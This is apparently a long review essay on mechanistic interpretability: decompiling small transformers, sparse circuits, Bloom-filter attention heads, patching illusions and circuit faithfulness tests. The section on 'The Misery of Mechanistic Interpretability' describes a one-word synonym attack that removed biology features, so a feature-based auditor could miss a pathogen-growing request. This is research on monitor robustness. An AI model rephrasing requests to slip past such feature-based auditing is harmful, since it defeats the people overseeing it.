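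Decompiling the model trained to sort numbers revealed a less familiar algorithm, which could not have been inferred from the task alone. A person writing in RASP might count how many numbers are smaller than each item to find its place in the sorted list, and Lindner and colleagues compile a program of this kind. The trained model instead finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4, the smallest, then 9, 10 and 15. When no larger number is left, its attention spreads out, and an MLP layer turns this into the end marker.

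### Which models decompile

Huang and colleagues tested the conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. They trace this conjecture partly to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). It is plausible because a rule such as "match the previous token" does not depend on the length of the input. To test it, they trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and evaluated them on inputs of up to 150.

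The table shows the best model for each task. "Generalises" means at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Each formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as that brackets must balance and nest at most four deep.

| Type of task | Tasks | Generalises | Generalises and decompiles | Does not generalise but decompiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
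| Formal language | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks that failed were copying strings with repeats, binary addition, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. The researchers also saved other models for the algorithmic tasks, including 11 from partway through training. In total, 13 of 31 models for algorithmic tasks decompiled, and these were exactly the ones that generalised. Including the formal languages, 22 of 48 models decompiled.

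The match between generalising and being decompilable is less exact when only the random starting weights change. The researchers trained ten models for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On one task, finding the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings, two models could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. On another, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

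The test also makes models that fail on long inputs harder to decompile, because the program has to reproduce their mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100. When they required the program to match the model only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six, so erratic mistakes explain only some of the failures.

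Failure to decompile a model doesn't prove that it has no program. The method depends on simplifying layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its own spread before passing it to the next component. The spread depends on every part of the vector, so the model can be split into separate lines of code only if a fixed scale can replace the spread. The method decompiled models for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but it failed at this step on the model for three deep, even though that model had perfect accuracy at every length. It seems unlikely that only this model lacked a counting procedure. However, most of the failed models stayed complicated even when the researchers pruned them without simplifying layer normalisation.

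A decompiled program can also be hard to read. Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from tables and sample inputs. For two of the 22 models, using primitives lowered match accuracy to 80% and 86%, below the threshold the pruned programs had passed.

All these models use GPT-2's design, have at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training text is so varied. It might still contain small programs for particular tasks, but the researchers have not tested this.

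### Training models to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the circuits simpler from the start. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, because a neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero.

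They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance, which is evidence of native use.

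The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections:

```
first MLP layer:   is_quote    positive at either kind of opening quote
                   quote_type  positive at a double quote, negative at a single one

attention head:    key = is_quote     value = quote_type     query = a constant
```

At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The sign determines which closing quote the model writes. In RASP terms, this is one `select` and one `aggregate`. This circuit uses nine of the components' 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the components do other things too.

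A second circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this description that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make a flat list look nested, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average until the list looked flat. The model made both mistakes. These predictions are stronger evidence than a low error on the original task, because the researchers derived them from the circuit before testing them.

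Huang and colleagues' program for brackets up to four deep also takes an average, but it avoids the second mistake. It subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones and compares the result with the share of the start marker, which appears exactly once. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the difference and the start marker's share are both 1/4, so the depth is 1. At a given depth, both values shrink by the same factor as the text gets longer. The description "counts the brackets" fits both models, so only the details of the computation show which one fails on long inputs.

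Readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

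### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A circuit in a sparse model shows one way a transformer can do a task. A dense model might do it differently, since it isn't trained to keep its connections few. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Sparse models are therefore readable at least partly because of their unusual training.

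Gao and colleagues have some evidence that dense models use the same mechanism as the sparse circuit. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, as the researchers had predicted from the circuit. This suggests that the dense models average over the text too, though other methods could also get worse on long lists.

They also trained a sparse model together with converters, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of a four-layer dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote after a double one. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

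These edits show that the dense model responds to a direction with the expected meaning, but not that it has the same nine-connection circuit, especially since training pushed the sparse model to imitate the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study a large model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than building a sparse copy of everything it does. So far they have tried bridges only on the small model and these two Python tasks.

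## When does a programming name mislead?

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, lets a program check whether it has seen an item before without storing the items themselves. It consists of a row of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions, each of which turns any item into the position of one bit. Adding an item sets its bits to 1. To check an item, the program looks at whether all of its bits are 1:

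```
add "doctor"       sets bits 2 and 7
add "patient"      sets bits 4 and 9

check "doctor"     bits 2 and 7 are both 1     →  seen
check "bus"        bit 3 is 0                  →  not seen
check "nurse"      bits 2 and 9 are both 1     →  seen (wrong)
```

A Bloom filter never misses an item that the program has added, but it can mistake a new item for an old one. The risk grows as the bits fill up:

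```
false positive rate ≈ ( 1 − e^(−kn/m) )^k        n = number of different items added
```

A Bloom filter tests membership, like `word in seen`, and despite its name has little to do with the list operation `filter`. With 10 bits and two hash functions, its false-positive rate is about 11% after two items and 75% after ten.

### Four candidate heads

*The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) proposed that some attention heads work like Bloom filters. Four of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small stood out. When a word such as "doctor" appeared twice in a sentence, their attention from the second occurrence to the first was 51 to 146 times as strong as their attention between unrelated words. For the next best head, the ratio was 2.7. The four heads almost never missed a repeat, but some of them also responded to synonyms such as "physician", which would count as false positives.

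Balogh first tested the formula by increasing the number of different words in the text. The false positive rate of head L3H0 (head 0 in layer 3, counting from 0) followed the predicted curve almost exactly, with a capacity of 59 bits. But texts with more different words were also longer. Balogh therefore repeated the experiment with every text padded to 200 tokens:

| Head | 5 different words | 20 words | 50 words | 100 words | 180 words |
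|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1H11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L0H1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| L0H5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| L3H0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Balogh withdrew the label because L3H0 attends to earlier text whether or not the word has appeared before. The length of the texts had produced the original curve.

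L0H1 and L0H5 detect repeats very accurately, but they don't follow the formula for a Bloom filter's false positive rate. The vectors in these heads have 64 numbers, and a Bloom filter with 64 bits would have a false positive rate of at least 94% after 180 words.

For the remaining head, L1H11, Balogh reports a perfect fit to the Bloom filter formula with about 5 bits and 0.86 hash functions, but cautions that five data points limit what the comparison can show. The evidence is even weaker than that, because three of the five points are at 100%, where almost any rising curve would end up, and a formula with two adjustable numbers can usually be made to fit the other two. A real Bloom filter also can't have 0.86 of a hash function. With exactly one, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−n/5), which still predicts 63% and 98% for the first two points. But the same curve would appear if each word in the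 text had an 18% chance of attracting the head's attention, with no bits or hashing.

The comparison also fails at a more basic level. A Bloom filter saves space by discarding the items, while an attention head keeps a separate key for every earlier position. Their errors also have different causes. An ordinary Bloom filter makes mistakes when items happen to share bits, so "nurse" is no more likely than "bus" to collide with "doctor". An attention head's mistakes come from similarity. L1H11 had a false positive rate of 85% for words very close to the original in GPT-2's vocabulary (a cosine similarity of 0.9) and 1% for more distant ones (0.4). Balogh therefore compares the heads to a later variant, the distance-sensitive Bloom filter, whose errors do depend on similarity. However, any head that matches queries with keys could make such errors.

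All three remaining heads already had a name, "duplicate-token heads", which researchers described in 2022. Such heads attend from a repeated word to its earlier copy. By the usual measure, the three rank first, second and fourth among GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads. Balogh argues that the new name captures how general they are, since the 2022 study looked only at repeated names. The three averaged 0.70 on a score for how well they respond to other repeated words, compared with 0.49 for other duplicate-token heads. This is a useful finding, but the old name already covers it and the Bloom filter formula doesn't predict it. The formula does predict the capacity curve, but two of the three heads don't follow that curve. "Duplicate-token head" implies less about how the heads work, and it fits all three.

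Both names may still describe only part of what the heads do. Replacing the output of each of the four original candidate heads with its average made GPT-2's predictions 9.3% worse on sentences with a repeated word and 13.0% worse on sentences without one. If the heads only detected repeats, the replacement should have had a larger effect on sentences with a repeated word. Balogh calls the evidence behavioural rather than mechanistic, which seems right.

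### Patches that open a new path

Most of Balogh's evidence consists of attention patterns. Patching would test the mechanism more directly, but a successful patch can mislead as well. As the section on joining operations mentioned, it may work through a pathway that the model normally leaves unused. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows this in a network small enough to check by hand. It copies its input x to the output through three neurons:

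```
hidden layer = (x, 0, x)          output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

destination, x = 1                hidden (1, 0, 1)     output 1
source, x = 5                     hidden (5, 0, 5)     output 5

swap h3                           hidden (1, 0, 5)     output 5
swap the direction h1 + h2        hidden (3, 2, 1)     output 5
```

The signal normally travels through h3. Neuron h1 also contains x but does not affect the output. Neuron h2 could affect the output but is always 0 in ordinary use. In the source, h1 + h2 is 4 higher than in the destination, and the last swap adds half of this difference to h1 and half to h2, which sets h2 to 2. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell the two swaps apart.

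The same researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should answer "Mary". The researchers trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

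| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the unread part of that direction eliminated most of this effect, as expected if the patch uses a dormant pathway.

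Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this reading in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the unread part can make a genuine direction look like an illusion. Even h3 in the small network has such a part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that swapping h3 without this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, but they don't rescale the shortened direction. Restoring it to length 1, as the original experiments do, gives 5 again. Doing the same for the illusory direction also gives 5, so in this network the check can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one.

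Wu and colleagues also regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The original researchers had already argued that a single component often carries only part of a signal, and that three components with this much effect would change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of another experiment is more convincing. In that experiment, the original researchers fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only return the source's answer, and recommend fitting on many examples and testing on different ones.

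Part of the disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues consider a dormant pathway a real property of the network, and they are right if the goal is to steer the model. But a pathway that the model doesn't normally use is not evidence for a claim about what it normally computes.

As Tanyel and Ayvaz propose, copying the whole state provides a simple reference because it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed. They report that on the CausalGym benchmark, the most common learned method typically has two to three times the effect of copying the whole state. In the table above, even the successful direction in the residual stream beats the whole stream by 17 percentage points, but that doesn't make it a cleaner representation of word order.

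### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

These experiments looked for straight directions in the model's vectors. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens when researchers allow any reversible map between the vectors and an algorithm's variables. Its theorem, that every algorithm then fits every network, rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
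- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- Some state in each layer can produce every possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, that every text leaves its own distinct state. The network then only has to keep texts distinct, because a sufficiently complex map can run the algorithm itself. The map can identify the text from the state, calculate what the algorithm would have computed, and choose a new state that gives the right output.

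The experiments dropped the theorem's last assumption. On the task with Mary and John, complex maps reached a perfect score on Pythia language models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to solve it after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

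An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, whose scores followed the model's performance more closely in the same experiment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. However, researchers who search with linear maps are unlikely to find one, which weakens this support. Small recurrent networks do have such representations. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

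Testing on unfamiliar inputs is useful for any map. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the complex map scored poorly. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one from limited examples and apply it to new inputs.

### Two explanations that both pass

A perfect score with a simple map can still leave more than one explanation. Take the sum x + y + z from the first section, and suppose the hidden layer holds the three numbers in three separate neurons. The output is their total. One researcher thinks the network adds x and y first, and another thinks it adds y and z first. Each picks the matching direction and swaps it:

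```
destination, 1 + 2 + 3                  hidden (1, 2, 3)      output 6
source, 4 + 7 + 10                      hidden (4, 7, 10)     output 21

"x + y first": swap h1 + h2, 3 → 11     hidden (5, 6, 3)      output 14 = 11 + 3
"y + z first": swap h2 + h3, 5 → 17     hidden (1, 8, 9)      output 18 = 1 + 17
```

Both predictions are correct, and would be for any numbers, so both hypotheses have an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. But the network computes neither intermediate sum, because it adds all three numbers in one step.

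The test can rule out some hypotheses. If an earlier layer had merged y and z into one number, no direction in this layer would hold x + y, and the first hypothesis would fail. To reject both hypotheses here, researchers would have to check how the model computes the values. They would find that no weight before this layer combines any two of the numbers.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It was small enough for them to check every candidate. Many different parts of the network could compute XOR on their own, and the neurons in each part could be interpreted in several ways. Two different algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, each in more than one place. XOR has only four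 possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts that might match an explanation.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. The description "the network adds x and y first" would predict every output correctly, but it would mislead someone who wanted to find and remove that step.

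Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, suggest choosing the shortest explanation that matches the model's components closely enough. In the example, "add the three numbers" is shorter than either hypothesis and also correct. The rule is harder to apply to programming terms because length depends on the vocabulary. `filter` is one word to a programmer, so an explanation that uses it looks short even if describing the component accurately requires a long list of exceptions. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends partly on who is interpreting the model.

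### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs checks against similar false findings, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's example, a probe used an untrained model's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive, and it did better than guessing because some information about the words survives even random processing.

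The remedy is to run the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model and check how much of the result remains. More specific versions reset only one block of layers or use a copy from early in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the basic version a low bar, and the Bloom filter study shows why. Balogh found no candidate heads in a randomly initialised GPT-2, so training must have produced the behaviour, but that doesn't show that "Bloom filter" is the right name for it.

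To decide between names, researchers need rival hypotheses and experiments for which those hypotheses predict different results. The right remedy also depends on the source of the ambiguity. Probes often leave many explanations open because they only have to fit the data, so restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. Patching experiments can have several answers when the network contains several pathways that would each be enough to produce the behavior, and researchers then need more targeted interventions.

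### What "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability" proves

Some programming descriptions come from a replacement network and not from the model itself. The two paths for 36+59, for example, came from a set of readable features trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how far such a replacement can depart from the original. Despite the title, they don't prove that interpretation is impossible. They prove that a particular algorithm gives a valid upper limit on the difference, under these conditions:

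- The limit covers one layer at a time.
- The inputs lie in a box, which means that each number in the layer's input vector stays within a fixed range.
- The limit applies to the largest difference in any single number of the output.

To build the box, the researchers swap words in a sentence for synonyms and enclose the resulting vectors. A limit of 0.5 means that, for any vector in the box, each number in the replacement's output is within 0.5 of the original's. The true maximum difference may be smaller, so they also search the box for large differences to get a lower limit on it. In GPT-2, both limits were higher in later layers, so the replacements do become less accurate there.

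They also tested whether paraphrasing changes which features are most active. When an attack replaced a single word, the average overlap between the top 20 features before and after ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across nine combinations of model and replacement, where 1 means identical. In their main example, the request to "culture a sample" activated several features related to biology, and the attack removed all of them. An auditor who relied on the features could miss a request about growing a pathogen.

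Two details weaken the example. The attack searched the box for the worst vector, and there may be no actual sentence that produces it. Swapping a single word for a synonym also changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time, so some of the features may have changed because the model's computation did.

Retraining one GPT-2 replacement to reduce the limit lowered it by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would remain for every input in the box. They can't yet combine the guarantees for single layers into one for a whole model. Their results don't affect the filter heads, whose queries belong to the original model, but they do mean that a description based on a replacement network needs to be tested by experiment on the model itself.

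### Tests for "this head filters"

A claim that an attention head filters a list should survive these tests (whether researchers find filters mainly because they choose list tasks is a separate problem):

1. **Rival descriptions.** The head might follow position, or look for something similar to the old answer. The swaps from lists without a fruit already count against the second possibility. An empty result would be another good test. When nothing passes, a program's `filter` returns an empty list, but attention weights always add up to 1. The head would have to attend to something outside the list, such as the marker at the start of the text.
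2. **New cases.** Researchers should fix the choice of heads and then predict the results for new categories, words and layouts. Since the known filter heads failed on rhymes, "filters by meaning" is a better description than "filters".
3. **A reference without training.** If researchers learn a direction inside the query, they should compare its effect with that of the whole query. The filter-head experiments swapped whole queries, which avoids this problem, but they did learn which heads to include. Swapping the queries of every head would provide a reference for that choice.
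4. **Random controls.** The same search should fail on an untrained model, and randomly chosen heads should fail too, as they did in the filter experiments.
5. **Models with known answers.** Researchers can compile one transformer that filters and another that gets the same answers by storing flags, then count how often the method names the wrong one. They should include networks that contain an unused copy of the test, like the bypass networks described earlier.
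6. **Ordinary use.** Disabling the filter heads damaged selection, but it removed their copying as well as the test. Replacing only their queries with an average query would remove the test and leave the copying intact. If the model then chose items from the list more or less at random, the damage would come from losing the test.

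## Are these abstractions common or cherry-picked?

An attention head could pass every test in the previous section and still play little part in most of what a model does, so we also need to know how much of the model's behaviour the reported operations explain. There is good evidence that Llama-70B's filter heads select items, but Sen Sharma and colleagues found them by giving the model lists to select from. That doesn't show how often the same heads matter when the model writes an email.

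### Where the selection happens

Researchers usually begin with an operation in mind and build tasks that need it. All six tasks in the filter experiments require a filter. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares the circuits for ten ways of editing a string, so every task is an operation by design. This is a sensible way to find out whether an operation exists, but it can't show how common the operation is.

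Circuit research also concentrates on what models get right. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) states the convention that a model should be able to solve the task being studied, because otherwise there may be no task behaviour to locate. Several experiments in earlier sections went further and dropped every prompt the model answered wrongly.

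The prompts tend to be short and regular too. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that most interpretability work on language models has used toy settings, short inputs or fixed templates. The agent tasks in their study average about 12,400 tokens, while the fruit prompt has fewer than 20.

Failed attempts are less likely to be published. *Fact Finding* is an exception, reporting that its simple hypotheses about recall were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own examples as success cases and a "biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that other researchers can falsify and reproduce, but those calls don't show how many failures went unpublished.

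### What a circuit leaves out

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of studying only correct answers. It compared the full GPT-2 small model with four circuits for the task with Mary and John, which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI). One was a much-studied circuit, and automatic methods had found the other three. With everything outside them replaced by average activations, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuits gave the right answer in the remaining error cases, so they describe an idealised GPT-2 that makes fewer mistakes.

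A circuit can fail to reproduce the model's mistakes and still get a high overall score, because the mistakes are rare. GPT-2 made 225 errors on one test set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced every correct answer but none of the errors would still agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of the prompts.

The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits preserve fewer wrong answers than right ones. In a test of Gemma-2 on science questions, errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. The gap is also partly due to wrong answers often being close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had given by similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank or vanished, but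 the gaps on IOI remained.

The researchers added 63 more combinations of attention head and position to the hand-built IOI circuit. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, and its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had therefore omitted parts that help decide the model's answers, and tests on correct answers could barely detect the omission.

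### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model has no statistical link to the performance of the full model.
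- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing one from an irrelevant path, which the researchers add at random for comparison.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
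| Choosing an end year later than the start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests. The induction and documentation circuits come from toy transformers, while the two circuits that fail every test come from GPT-2 small, a larger model. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about 50% of those in the circuit that handles years, without making either circuit a worse approximation of the model.

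The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored very slightly lower would fail, so failure doesn't show that a circuit approximates the model poorly. Both GPT-2 circuits approximated the model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. They clearly contain much of the mechanism, but they include connections that do little and leave out others that matter. The published account therefore covers only part of the computation, even on tasks that researchers chose for study.

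### The denominators that exist

The best-known figure on coverage comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they happened to try. They warn that this share is hard to quantify, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is therefore a rough success rate for a tool, and the true share of behaviour that runs on nameable operations could be higher or lower. Their work on rhyming poems has the same ambiguity. They found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems, and suggest that either the tool missed the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

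Tan and colleagues reported figures in April 2026 for a different method with a narrower purpose. They collected 926 wrong answers by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For each, they looked for the first token where the answer went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They also required the model to have preferred the wrong token by a clear margin. Only 17.0% of the failures on agent tasks and 40.7% of those in mathematics met these conditions.

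For most of the clean cases outside mathematics, a map of which input words had influenced the model's choice gave a clue to why it failed. For example, one model gave too little weight to an instruction not to use commas. Even a more detailed analysis left many of the mathematical failures unexplained. Such a clue also explains much less than identifying an operation such as a filter would, so the share of failures that researchers could trace to an error in a named operation must be even smaller.

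| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Prompts that gave satisfying insight | About a quarter |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Poems with features for a planned word | About half |
| Tan and colleagues | Benchmark failures clean enough to analyse | 196 of 926 (21%) |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Relations that one matrix captured for most subjects | 48% of 47 |
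| Huang and colleagues | Small trained models that decompiled | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| Shi and colleagues | Circuits from trained models that passed all three tests | 0 of 4 |

The units differ too much for an average to be meaningful. None of the rows comes from a random sample of what a large model does in ordinary use.

### Parts that several tasks share

If many tasks share the same parts, a few explanations could cover a lot of behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 Medium. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), and the other described three coloured objects on a table and asked for the colour of one of them. In both tasks, early attention heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover heads" copy one of the available options into the answer. The tasks shared 25 of the 32 most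 important attention heads, or 78%.

The circuits differ mainly between these two steps. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, other heads point the mover heads towards the object in the question, and the inhibition heads produce only a noisy signal. The researchers therefore made four heads attend to the two wrong colours: three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This is strong evidence that the parts work together in the same way in both tasks. It doesn't show that GPT-2 could have solved the problem alone, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong.

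The 78% overlap is also not typical. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task after noticing that it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for IOI. They also examined two less similar tasks. The circuit for choosing a later year shared 17% of its components with IOI and 22% with the colour task, and the circuit for naming capital cities shared 25% with both. In the larger GPT-2 XL, IOI and the colour task shared none of their ten most important heads, although several heads still acted as mover heads in both. The mover role seems to be more widely shared than the particular heads that perform it.

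Overlap between circuits may not indicate a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, once from attention heads and MLP layers and once from single neurons. Unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions shared many of the larger components. For circuits made of these components, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit, using one search method. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points, but the neurons varied so much between examples that those common to most examples made up only about 4% of a typical circuit.

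In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. This overlap doesn't show that the tasks use the same algorithm, since two programs can both allocate memory and still run different algorithms. Merullo and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because they compared attention heads with identifiable roles and predicted the effect of an intervention. Li and Subramani also suggest a more favourable reading of the overlap, in which training produces general operations for retrieval and binding, and models generalise partly by reusing them.

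### Do tasks force these operations on a network?

There is a good argument that programming operations should be common. A model that can pick out any kind of item from any list can't have stored every combination of list and question, so it has to represent the items and the test for choosing among them, and combine the two. Reusing the same parts for many such questions takes fewer of its limited weights than building new parts each time.

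*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence that tasks shape a network's structure. It compares circuits for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that use the same network in the human brain tended to use overlapping neurons in language models, and tasks that use different brain networks used distinct neurons. Brains and language models developed in very different ways, so the demands of the tasks are a plausible cause of this similarity. But overlapping neurons show only that tasks share resources, and a category like "social reasoning" is much broader than an abstraction like "filter".

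The argument from task demands also mostly concerns what the model must achieve, rather than how it does so. Llama-70B selects items in two different ways depending on the order of the prompt, and it seems to count without relying much on its filter heads. If a rough association gives the right answer often enough, training may not produce a general operation.

The opposing argument is that researchers recognise only what they can name. For example, Huang and colleagues' library of named operations covered only about a third of the `select` steps in their decompiled models, even though each model had learned a single, well-defined task. A catalogue of named operations would miss the rest, along with the transformations in Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers found but could not describe.

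Both arguments are probably right, but about different behaviours. Programming operations seem most likely where the text requires exact bookkeeping and shortcuts fail, as in code, tables and lists of who owns what. They seem less likely when a model recalls facts or chooses a tone. How much of a model's work falls into each group has to be measured, since it can't be deduced from the argument from demands.

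### What a blind search adds

Letting software find the parts can reduce researchers' influence. Chen and colleagues' search recovered the structure of eight requests about a table without seeing their labels. The search could have failed, so its success is better evidence than a match that a researcher made by eye. But Chen and colleagues chose the task knowing it had exactly that structure.

He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to build a whole vocabulary of reusable parts, which they call modular circuits. Their method, ModCirc, works in three steps:

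1. Find the circuits for several tasks and keep the pieces that appear in more than one.
2. Train a second network to divide these pieces into compact modules.
3. Show another language model the texts that activate each module most and ask it to describe the module's function.

ModCirc identified modules in a medical model with 8 billion parameters and tested them on four new medical tasks. On average, a module appeared in the circuits of 32% to 37% of tasks, compared with at most 21% for modules from simpler methods. But the modules' descriptions were only about as consistent across tasks as those from the simpler methods, with scores between 0.26 and 0.40. The score is the largest share of tasks in which a module has the same meaning, so a module with a different meaning in each of the four tasks would still score 0.25. These scores are therefore not good evidence that the modules keep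 doing the same job across tasks.

In GPT-2 small, modules from four other language tasks included 23 of the 25 components in the IOI circuit and 7 of the 8 in a circuit for acronyms. But the modules' descriptions were much vaguer than the original ones. "Extracting and assessing contextual relevance" described heads that copy names and suppress repeated ones, and "extracting contextual relevance" described heads that copy capital letters. These phrases are general enough to fit almost any attention head.

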